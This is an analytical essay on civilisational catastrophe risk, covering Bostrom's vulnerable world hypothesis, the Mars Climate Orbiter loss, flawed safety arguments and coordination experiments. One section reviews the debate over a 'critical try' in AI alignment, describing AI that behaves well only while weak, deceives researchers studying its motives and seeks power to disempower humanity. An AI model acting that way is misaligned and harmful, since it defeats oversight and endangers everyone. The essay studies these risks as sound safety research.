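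The hypothesis states that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

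- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially where national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

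Easy nuclear weapons are an example of Bostrom's Type 1, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough to devastate civilisation. In Type 2a, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause the destruction, as two nuclear powers would if whoever struck first were sure to survive. In Type 2b, a great many people each gain by doing a little damage, and the damage adds up, as in a worse version of climate change. In Type 0, the leading actors would go ahead even if they were coordinating well, because they do not see the danger. Bostrom illustrates this risk with an American nuclear test in 1954 that exploded with a force of 15 megatons. Scientists had predicted 6 because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

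Only Type 1 closely matches the at-least-one formula. Type 2b follows the summation rule, so a few people who refuse to cooperate would not be fatal. In Type 0, even perfect cooperation would not help. For Type 1, Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, whatever the punishment. Suppose the figure is exactly one in a million and one such person is enough. If only a thousand specialists can use the technology, the chance that they include such a person is 0.1 percent. With a million users, the chance is 63 percent, and with ten million, there is almost certain to be at least one.

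### Why Bostrom turns to policing and world governance

Bostrom considers milder remedies first. Screening the staff of a few laboratories could help while only specialists can use a technology, and a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA so that customers do not need their own machines. These measures delay the danger but do not help once the materials are widely available.

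Bostrom estimates that halving the number of destructive people would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose there are 8,000 of them, and that the number needed is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on. Halving the group to 4,000 prevents the disaster only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000, which is true in about 8 percent of the cases where 8,000 would have been enough.

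He concludes that a general defence would require states to be able to intercept almost anyone preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. However, policing within states wouldn't stop states from attacking each other, and one state that refused to police its citizens could leave everyone exposed to a deadly engineered disease. The defence would therefore also require a world authority able to enforce cooperation between states on both problems.

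Bostrom also argues against waiting to build such a system until the danger is obvious, because building it would take years and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He suggests that states could build it in advance without fully using it, but admits that even this would make oppression more likely.

### Criticisms of the hypothesis and the remedy

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such near-inevitable ruin is extremely unlikely even if the default condition continues. Nielsen takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but doubts that anyone can test it in the usual way, since it concerns every technology that people might invent. He adds that a technology's destructiveness depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings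 and a fire brigade. Progress can therefore lower p as well as raise it. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to the urn analogy because it treats invention as essentially random. He compares a technology to a car, which looks hopelessly complicated to its owner but not to a good mechanic, and proposes that researchers map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones in advance. This would help with dangers that experts can foresee, but the 1954 test suggests that they can miss something important even in a device they designed themselves.

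The remedy may also create new dangers. Bostrom accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The at-least-one formula applies to this danger too. Suppose a surveillance system removes a 10 percent risk of devastation over the next century, but each year there is a 0.1 percent chance that a tyrant takes permanent control of it. The risk of permanent tyranny over the century is then about 9.5 percent, nearly as large as the risk the system removed. These figures are invented, but anyone who defends the remedy needs to estimate the real ones.

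Ćirković also argues that surveillance may produce more of the people it is meant to catch. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He claims that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the apocalyptic residual. A novel is not evidence of how large that share is, but if a surveillance system stops nine out of ten attacks and makes attempts ten times as common, the risk stays the same.

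Nielsen thinks there are probably other solutions, but he also asks whether it is possible to design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks and strongly guarantee existing liberties. He does not offer a design. He argues that few people have tried to create one, since most surveillance systems have served the regimes that built them, with little outside oversight.

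### Manheim's fragile world

Civilisation might also fail without a black ball and without anyone wishing it harm. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that useful technologies can accumulate until the whole system is fragile enough to collapse. If a system needs every one of its N components, and component i fails at rate Fᵢ, the whole fails at the rate

1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − F_N).

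This is the at-least-one formula with a separate probability for each part. Manheim's example is farming. A traditional farm depended on the family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm depends on satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and thousands of other farms depend on the same ones. If each input has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, a farm that needs three inputs has a 3 percent chance that at least one fails, and a farm that needs thirty has a 26 percent chance. If each of the thirty has an equally reliable and independent spare, the chance that some input and its spare both fail is 0.3 percent.

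Manheim thinks competition tends to remove the spares because they cost money. A company that fails can lose only its own business, so it spends less on reliability than would be best for everyone who depends on it. Companies may also not know what they depend on. After the 2011 tsunami shut a factory in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from it.

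This fragility would lead to the collapse of civilisation only if people could not go back to simpler systems, perhaps because the old machines and skills are gone. Failures would also have to be rare enough for complexity to build up unnoticed, and then spread from one system to another or strike many at once. Manheim adds that moderate spending on safety could make matters worse by reducing the frequency of small failures, which hides the larger danger.

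Better policing would not reduce this risk, and Manheim recommends research into technologies that make systems more resilient. His evidence supports the claim that hidden dependence is common. The claim that collapse becomes nearly certain has much weaker support, since Manheim accepts that it fails if any one of several assumptions is false. He also notes that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be, which shows that systems can become more complex without becoming more fragile.

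### How far to trust the formula

The formula is correct if participants are equally risky, fail independently and do not learn from one another. Real participants break all of these assumptions, which makes the formula's estimate too high in some ways and too low in others.

Participants differ in how careful they are, so a calculation based on the typical participant underestimates the total risk. Suppose nineteen developers each meet the limit of 0.05 percent and the twentieth has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is 5.9 percent, compared with 1 percent if all twenty met the limit. Eliminating the risk from the nineteen would lower the total only to 5 percent, while halving the risk from the twentieth would lower it to 3.4 percent.

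They also differ in capability, which usually lowers the risk. If only three of the twenty could build something that dangerous, then n is 3, and each could run a risk of 0.33 percent without taking the total over 1 percent. n rises again as the technology becomes cheaper.

Correlated failures make it less likely that at least one participant fails, as long as each participant's own risk stays the same. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a technology has a hidden danger. If it does, each of twenty developers has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, and if it does not, none of them will. Each developer's overall risk is 5 percent. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 64 percent, but here it is about 10 percent. Limiting each developer's risk to 0.05 percent still keeps the total risk within 1 percent however their failures are related,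 but that limit may be stricter than necessary.

The drawback of correlation is that failures happen together. When they occur in this example, about ten of the twenty developers would fail, which is much worse if people were relying on the others to limit the damage. Correlation also both helps and hurts in the unilateralist's curse. If half of the variation in the five actors' errors comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one takes the bad action falls from 58 to 41 percent. But a vote then becomes a weaker safeguard, because the voters tend to make the same mistakes. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90 percent take their opinion from the same guru, and suggests that people should think independently but act together.

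Failed attempts and near misses can lower the risk by giving warning. A group with a 1 percent chance of disaster each year has a 39 percent chance of disaster over fifty years. If there is also a 10 percent chance of a near miss each year, and the first one frightens everyone into cutting the yearly risk to 0.1 percent, the fifty-year risk falls to about 13 percent.

This assumes that people act on the warning. Bostrom expects strong public support for drastic measures after the destruction of a few cities, but he points out that both sides in the Cold War understood the danger of nuclear annihilation and still achieved only limited disarmament. A successful attack could also raise the risk by giving others the idea. And some technologies may give no warning. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a team of five people with moderate skills works for a year on a biological weapon, and a single release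 kills billions.

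## Failures that allow no second attempt

Near misses reduce risk only if people survive them and can then change course. The third step of the argument is that the failure is irrecoverable, meaning that those affected cannot repair the damage or try again. An irrecoverable failure differs from a large loss, a deadline and a first attempt, although a single event can involve all four.

A first attempt calls for unusual care when failure would be irrecoverable and there is some reason to expect it. If a billion-dollar factory burns down, the owner can still rebuild it with better sprinklers. If an asteroid will hit the Earth in ten years and an interceptor misses it after two, there is still time to send another. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a first attempt. If the bottle contained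 a deadly poison, the drinker would never learn from the mistake, but poison is so unlikely that nobody needs to worry.

Whether a failure allows a second attempt also depends on whose failure it is. A spacecraft that burns up cannot be recovered, but the agency that built it can usually build another.

### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the Martian weather and relay signals for a lander, Mars Polar Lander, due to arrive ten weeks later. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California managed the project and navigated the spacecraft. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver built it and ran its daily operations. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the orbiter's loss to a mismatch in the units the two teams used.

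The orbiter steadied itself with flywheels and fired small thrusters whenever the wheels built up too much momentum. Each firing also nudged the spacecraft off its path. Ground software reported the size of these nudges in pound-seconds, although the agreed specification required newton-seconds, and JPL's navigators assumed the figures were metric. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so they underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor.

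The firings also happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The orbiter's solar panel was on one side, so sunlight pushed on the spacecraft unevenly. Engineers had planned to flip it every day to cancel this effect, but they dropped the plan and did not tell the navigators.

The teams had several chances to catch the mistake. A full test of the ground software against its specification would probably have revealed it, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had run one. The spacecraft's own computer calculated the same nudges in the correct units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. In April 1999, within a week of first using the ground software's files, they noticed that the figures looked too low. They could not easily confirm this, because they measured speed only along the line between the Earth and the spacecraft,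 and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. One of their three ways of calculating the path kept putting the spacecraft closer to Mars than the others did. They raised the discrepancies informally and by e-mail, but nobody resolved them.

If five independent checks each had an 80 percent chance of catching a mistake, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 times. The orbiter's checks were not independent, because the same problems weakened several of them at once. NASA found that there were too few navigators, and that they knew too little about the spacecraft and had poor contact with the engineers in Denver. An official quoted in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* blamed NASA's failure to detect the error more than the error itself.

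On 15 September, the team made the last planned course correction, which should have brought the orbiter to within 226 kilometres of Mars. Over the following week, the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival it fell to 110. The orbiter could survive a pass as low as 80 kilometres. People discussed an emergency correction, but nobody had finished preparing for one, and the automatic arrival sequence left no time to send the commands and check the result.

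The true figure was about 57 kilometres. On 23 September, the orbiter's signal disappeared 49 seconds earlier than expected and never came back. The spacecraft had either broken up in the atmosphere or flown into orbit around the Sun. It could not have made another attempt, because its main engine was meant to use up its oxidiser in a single 16-minute burn. Engineers found the units error six days later.

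For most of the nine-month flight, people could have fixed this mistake by correcting some software and adjusting the course. It became irrecoverable only at the very end. The third premise can therefore become true only in a project's last hour, which makes early detection very valuable.

The loss was not final for NASA as a whole. The investigators wrote their report quickly so that the Mars Polar Lander team could use it, and recommended checking the units and preparing an emergency correction. These lessons were sound, but the lander was still lost on 3 December. A later review concluded that the probable cause was a different fault, in which the lander's software mistook the jolt of its legs unfolding for a landing and shut off the engines too early.

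### Yudkowsky's one critical try

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky uses space probes to argue that people will have only one real chance to get superintelligent AI right. Developers must solve alignment, which means giving an AI goals that people would endorse, before any AI system could kill everyone if it tried. If they make a serious enough mistake, nobody will be left to correct it.

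Each of his historical examples counters a reason to think that a project allows more attempts than it seems to. One such reason is that engineers can send corrections later. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new battery software in 1982. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive the corrections that engineers had planned to send if they made a mistake.

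A project can fail on its only attempt even when people understand the science and can test the parts. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, after an 11-month flight and three days before it was to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience with earlier probes, but no test on the ground had reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

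The Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929, shows that experience can also mislead. The French had learned from the First World War and expected the forests of the Ardennes to delay a German attack by several days. The Germans came through faster in 1940, and France fell before it could apply the lesson. Historians would add that the fortifications largely did their job of pushing the attack elsewhere, and that the plan for the rest of the front failed.

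Yudkowsky argues that AI is a harder case than any of these. Developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but a system that could succeed in taking power may behave differently. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The person may be equally clever both times, and may repay the ten dollars because stealing it would not be worth it.

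These examples show that careful people with relevant experience can still fail at the decisive moment, but not how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose three failures. Carlsmith mentions the moon landing as a complex project that worked the first time, after people had learned enough in safer conditions. Having a single attempt does not by itself make success unlikely. Germany succeeded in 1940 with only one chance to break through.

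### How much people can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that there will be a critical try but thinks that people can learn a great deal before it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he notes that researchers can already study small-scale models of alignment failures, study deception in weaker systems, and try to understand how AI systems work internally. He also doubts that developers will face one drastic jump from weak systems to powerful ones, since they can keep training and testing as capabilities gradually rise.

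He is optimistic mainly about the science. Companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures will not force them to solve it. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, because they would have to act on careful reasoning before any disaster had proved it right.

Carlsmith ties a critical try to the moment when AI could disempower all of humanity if it tried. One system might be able to do this alone, several might have to coordinate, or many might do it without coordinating, by each seeking power over the same period. He thinks people should try to ensure that no single system ever reaches this position, for instance by spreading power widely and improving defences. Preventing a group of systems from reaching it would be harder, because people may need some powerful AI systems to restrain others.

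In 2026, Yudkowsky responded to proposals of this kind that if the restraining systems also fail, everyone still dies and nobody can try again. He is right about how bad a failure would be, but a proposal that made failure much less likely would still be very valuable.

Most of these replies predate the argument they now seem to answer. Christiano was responding to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which accepts that alignment would be possible with a hundred years and unlimited retries. It warns that developers will instead have to rely on clumsy early methods, as they did for decades with neural networks before finding simpler components that worked better. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often slid from "one critical try" to "nothing can be learned beforehand". Yudkowsky explicitly rejects the second claim in the 2026 essay, so the complaint does not apply there, though it may apply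 to his earlier writing.

In a comment on the newer essay, *Irretrievability*, Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, agrees that each new level of capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. But he expects preparation to change that chance substantially. People can study weaker systems, strengthen society's defences and use weaker AI to help with the research. How much this helps depends on how long they have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the later ones. Marks sees his disagreement with Yudkowsky as quantitative, and says the essay did not change his estimate.

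Both sides accept that there may be only one critical try and that people can learn something before it. They disagree about how much of that learning will still apply to more powerful systems, and whether it will be enough. Even people who agree on how much will apply could disagree about whether it is enough. Suppose a powerful AI system could have any of ten independent fatal flaws, and work on weaker systems lets developers find and fix eight of them. If each flaw had a 10 percent chance of being present, this lowers the chance of at least one fatal flaw from 65 percent to 19 percent, but if each had a 50 percent chance, it lowers it only from 99.9 percent to 75 percent.

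The calculation also assumes that the remaining flaws are no worse than the ones people found. Yudkowsky's comparison with the loan gives a reason to doubt this, because a system that behaves well only while it is weak would pass the tests that matter most. Carlsmith also singles out the possibility that AI systems will actively work against attempts to study their motives. Christiano thinks researchers can study this kind of deception in advance and, if they solve it, could then study the other problems. He may be right, but he doesn't show that a solution for weak systems would work for strong ones. Without good evidence about that, neither confidence nor despair seems justified.

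### When the safety argument is wrong

Developers who have fixed every flaw they know of still need a way to judge whether a fatal one remains. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why a very low estimate of risk can be misleading. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, that is its probability if their argument is sound. The chance that the argument contains a mistake may be much greater than one in a billion.

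Let X mean that the disaster happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The symbol ¬A means that the argument is flawed, and P(X | A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The total probability is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

In their example, the experts' figure, P(X | A), is one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so the chance that it is flawed is only one in a thousand. If it is flawed, the chance of disaster is still only one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is therefore 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The first half adds almost nothing, so the total is about a thousand times the experts' figure.

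A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many mistakes never lead to a retraction, but some retractions are for fraud, and error rates may be lower in fields such as physics.

"Probing the Improbable" divides mistakes into three kinds. The calculation may be wrong, as with Mars Climate Orbiter. The model may leave out something important, as when bomb designers ignored a reaction in lithium before the 1954 test described earlier. Or the underlying theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

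Long safety arguments are especially vulnerable to error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, began operating, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, through an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed.

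The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the stars had survived natural collisions of the same kind. But observers can exist only on a planet that has survived, so they would see this evidence even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't mean that the danger was real, but people had relied on this argument without knowing about the flaw.

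One objection to the formula is that extra uncertainty could lower an estimate as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value would be higher. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the experts' figure should stand, the estimate in their example rises to about one in ten million.

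An estimate of the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to defend, because people usually have little basis for it. In the table, the experts' figure stays at one in a billion and the other two numbers vary.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
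| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 million |

The totals differ by a factor of 5,000, so the formula is better at showing that a tiny estimate is unreliable than at replacing it. The formula also matters less when the original estimate is higher. A developer might claim a 0.1 percent risk, the limit that Clymer and colleagues suggest as an example. If the argument for that figure had a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant a 10 percent chance of disaster, the estimate would double to about 0.2 percent.

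The last row of the table shows that people can make real progress by combining independent arguments. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider took this approach to the fear that the machine might create black holes. Physicists argued that any such black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that matter could trap. If that argument was wrong too, the survival of very dense stars showed that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly did not exist.

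The two arguments in the table must be independent. If they relied on a shared theory with a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the total risk would be about one in ten million, or 50 times higher. A second team repeating the calculation would catch arithmetic mistakes, but not a mistake in the theory both teams use.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, faced this problem before anyone had written down the formula. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe checked the idea and soon concluded that this would not happen.

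The best-known written calculation dates from 1946, a year after the first test. In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusion would produce with the energy that the air would radiate away. They found that the losses were greater at every temperature, even under pessimistic assumptions about how easily nitrogen reacts. The margin was smallest, with losses about 1.6 times the gains, at temperatures far beyond the reach of the bombs then under consideration. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

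In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. In her account, three in a million was the highest risk that Compton would accept, and the calculations came out slightly below it. Popular accounts often present this figure as the scientists' estimate of the risk. Compton's memoir, published in 1956, gives no such number. He wrote that the work could continue only if the scientists firmly concluded that a bomb could not ignite the air or the sea. Bethe later rejected the story of a three in a million chance.

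The figure is therefore poor evidence of what the physicists believed. It rests on a conversation about events 17 years earlier. The 1946 report contains no probability, and a comparison of energy gains and losses could not have produced one by itself. In the formula's terms, the physicists argued that P(X | A) was zero, so any remaining risk had to come from the chance that they were wrong.

A limit of three in a million would have been very hard to meet. If there was a 1 percent chance of a serious mistake in the argument, the chance that such a mistake would lead to disaster had to be below 0.03 percent. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at the limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

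In 1954, a mistake about lithium made a bomb more than twice as powerful as predicted, which is a good reason not to assume that the chance of error was negligible. But an error of that size would not have made it possible for the first bombs to ignite the air in 1945, because at the temperatures they could reach, energy losses exceeded gains by far more than a factor of two.

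## Coordination when nobody gains by cheating

None of the Manhattan Project's scientists could have gained by igniting the atmosphere. The fourth step of the argument is that participants' own incentives do not bring everyone up to the standard needed. This step is hardest to defend when, as here, a participant who cuts corners suffers along with everyone else. Participants would then do less only if they feared that someone else would, making their own extra effort a waste.

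### The minimum-effort game

Economists study this fear with the minimum-effort game, in which a player's payoff is

a × (lowest effort) − b × (own effort), with a > b > 0.

Here a is what each player gains when the group's lowest effort rises by one unit, and b is what a unit of effort costs the player who makes it. Experimenters often add a constant to every payoff so that nobody loses money.

Suppose everyone chooses the same effort. A player who does one unit more loses b and gains nothing, because the lowest effort doesn't change. A player who does one unit less saves b but loses a, which is larger. Neither change helps the player, so every equal level of effort is an equilibrium, though all the players would prefer the highest.

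In the minimum-effort game, a player who expects high effort from the others does best by matching it, so someone who promises high effort has no reason to break the promise unless they doubt the rest of the group. In a free-rider problem, by contrast, each person does better by not contributing. Suppose ten people can pay into a fund, and each dollar returns 50 cents to every one of them. The group receives $5 for each dollar, but the person who pays it loses 50 cents whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to pay.

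That doubt grows with the number of players. In the best-known version, players choose an effort from 1 to 7, a is 20 cents, b is 10 cents and the constant is 60 cents. Everyone earns $1.30 if all choose 7, and 70 cents if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns 10 cents. If players consider only 7 and 1, choosing 7 has the higher expected payoff only when the chance that all the others choose it is above b/a, which is one half. A player with one partner therefore has to be 50 percent sure of that partner, while a player with fourteen others who choose independently has to be about 95 percent sure of each one. The number of players matters, even though it isn't in the payoff formula, for the same reason that an accident is more likely with twenty developers than with one.

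### The least motivated participant

Besides fear, differences between participants can be an obstacle. In Varian's model of a shared computer system, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost limits how secure the system can be.

One reluctant participant can raise the risk for everyone, as an invented example shows. Ten firms share a system, and each gains 100 if it works. The chance of failure is e⁻ˣ, where x is the lowest effort among them, so each extra unit of effort reduces the risk by less than the one before. A firm that pays c per unit of effort stops when the chance of failure has fallen to c/100. Nine of the firms pay 1 per unit and would bring the risk down to 1 percent, but the tenth pays 20 and stops at 20 percent. The system therefore fails one time in five, even if all the firms trust each other completely.

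The ideal risk for the group depends on the average cost, which is 2.9 in this example, so the ideal risk is 2.9 percent. The nine firms could reach it by paying most of the tenth firm's costs, and all ten would end up better off. The problem is unequal costs, and a subsidy solves it without anyone having to police the tenth firm.

Varian also considers an attacker whose effort cancels out the defender's. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up. If it is higher, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to make the greatest effort possible. In a system with several owners, an attacker would presumably look for the owner who cares least.

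### What strangers do

Theory predicts that free riding is rarest under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong support for this prediction when players moved one after another. When players chose at the same time, they made only partial progress towards the best outcome. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, read the early experiments as showing substantial success only in groups of two.

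The classic evidence on larger groups is *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played the version with seven effort levels for ten rounds. They could not talk and learned only the result of each round. From the fourth round on, at least one person in every group chose 1. Of the 14 pairs who kept the same partner, 12 reached 7.

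The experimenters also set the cost of effort to zero, and the large groups quickly raised their effort to 7. When the cost returned, effort collapsed again, even in groups that had just succeeded. The players had all seen that high effort was possible, but this did not reassure them once being wrong could cost them money again.

Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* compiles results from several experiments with seven effort levels. The table shows the lowest effort in each group's fifth round. The second column shows how confident a player would need to be in each of the others to prefer effort level 7 to level 1 under the original payoffs.

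| Players | Confidence needed | Groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 71% | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 87% | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 91% | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 92% | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | about 95% | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Success drops sharply between two players and three. The rows for larger groups are based on few observations, and later results are slightly more encouraging. Riedl and colleagues had eight fixed groups of eight people play for 30 rounds, and three of the groups held an effort of 7 for part of that time.

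Their three fixed groups of 24 show how the collapse begins. In the first round, 44 percent of players chose 7 and only 7 percent chose 1. But each group contained at least one person who chose 1, so everyone who had chosen 7 earned almost nothing. These few low choices made most of the others pessimistic too, and they cut their own effort. From the thirteenth round, at least 90 percent of players chose 1 or 2.

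### Growth, exclusion and friendship

Many firms are much larger than these groups and still manage to coordinate. Weber tested the idea that they succeed because they start small. Each group started with two players, and Weber added others, nearly always one at a time, until there were twelve. In nine of the groups, the newcomers had seen the results of every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had. Five of these nine groups kept their lowest effort at 3 or above for at least two rounds at full size, and three of the five reached 7. In the other four groups, the lowest effort fell to 1.

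Knowing the history was essential. In three further groups whose newcomers knew nothing about earlier rounds, the lowest effort had dropped to 1 by the time there were eight players. It also dropped to 1 in all five groups that started with twelve players. Because there were so few groups, the advantage of informed growth over starting large is only weakly significant when each group counts as one observation. However, no earlier experiment had produced a group of twelve with a lowest effort of 7.

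In a follow-up, Weber let four people act as managers and decide how quickly their groups would grow. All four added players too fast, and effort fell. The experiment let two of them start over, and by growing more slowly they built groups of twelve with lowest efforts of 6 and 7.

In an experiment by Riedl and colleagues, players chose an effort each round and named the people they wanted to interact with. Two players interacted only if both agreed. A player's reward depended on the lowest effort among their own partners and rose with the number of partners. Nine out of ten groups of eight and two of the three groups of 24 reached a lowest effort of 7 within ten rounds. The groups of 24 had started with just as many players at effort 1 as the fixed groups that collapsed. Total earnings were 40 to 60 percent higher than in fixed groups.

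Players quickly dropped partners who made too little effort. If someone made less effort than a partner and less than all of that partner's other contacts, the partner broke off contact in the next round 39 percent of the time. The figure was under 1 percent for people who had matched or exceeded their partner's effort. Players who lost a partner after making too little effort usually responded by doing more. About half the time, dropping someone reduced the immediate earnings of the player who did it. Once nearly everyone chose 7, players had little reason to drop anyone.

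Exclusion punishes low effort, but it also protects the people who use it, because a former partner's choices no longer affect their reward. One player in a group of 24 repeatedly went back to low effort, and some of the others eventually refused to deal with that person. In a fixed group, the same player would have held back the other 23. Exclusion therefore works partly by suspending the weakest-link rule, much as an inner wall does on Hirshleifer's island. The experiment shows what people can achieve when they can protect themselves separately, but it is much weaker evidence about a disease or a weapon that would reach everyone.

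Members of some groups trust each other before they start. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022), in *Measuring “Group Cohesion” to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships*, recruited friends in sets of four and either kept them together or mixed them with strangers. The groups then played eight rounds of a game with five effort levels. The payoffs were deliberately harsh. Each unit of effort cost 50 points, and each unit of the group's lowest effort was worth only 60. A player had to be 94 percent sure that each of the three others would choose the highest effort to prefer it to the lowest, about the same confidence that the original game requires in a group of twelve.

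To measure cohesion, the researchers asked each player to rate how close they felt to each of the others, from 1 to 7, and averaged the players' lowest ratings. Effort usually fell to the lowest level in groups with low cohesion, while groups with high cohesion tended to maintain theirs. Across 65 groups in Nottingham, a group's lowest effort in the final round was about half a point higher for each extra point of cohesion. An independent team in Birmingham repeated the experiment with 69 groups, following a preregistered plan, and found an increase of 0.4 points.

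Cohesion accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between groups in the first study and a sixth in the second, and close groups may differ from others in ways nobody measured. The most useful finding is that cohesion seemed to help mainly because players in close groups expected more effort from one another, which fits a game where people hold back only because they doubt others will make the effort. Concern for each other's earnings seemed to matter much less.

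### Thresholds and pledges

In all these games, players know exactly what an extra unit of effort is worth. People trying to prevent a disaster often know only that some level of precaution would be enough. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* reports an experiment on this problem with groups of ten. Each player had 20 tokens, and everyone lost €15 if the group missed a threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, every player had to contribute at least 15 tokens, or a randomly drawn amount between 10 and 20 in an uncertain version. Under the summation rule, the group's total had to reach 150 tokens, or between 100 and 200 in the uncertain version.

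The players first chose without communicating. They then joined new groups without learning the results of the first round. Each player pledged a contribution and proposed a total for the group, and then chose again. The pledges were not binding. The table shows the average chance of reaching the threshold.

| Combination rule and threshold | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link, known threshold | 30% | 90% |
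| Weakest-link, uncertain threshold | 2% | 15% |
| Summation, known threshold | 30% | 60% |
| Summation, uncertain threshold | 37% | 50% |

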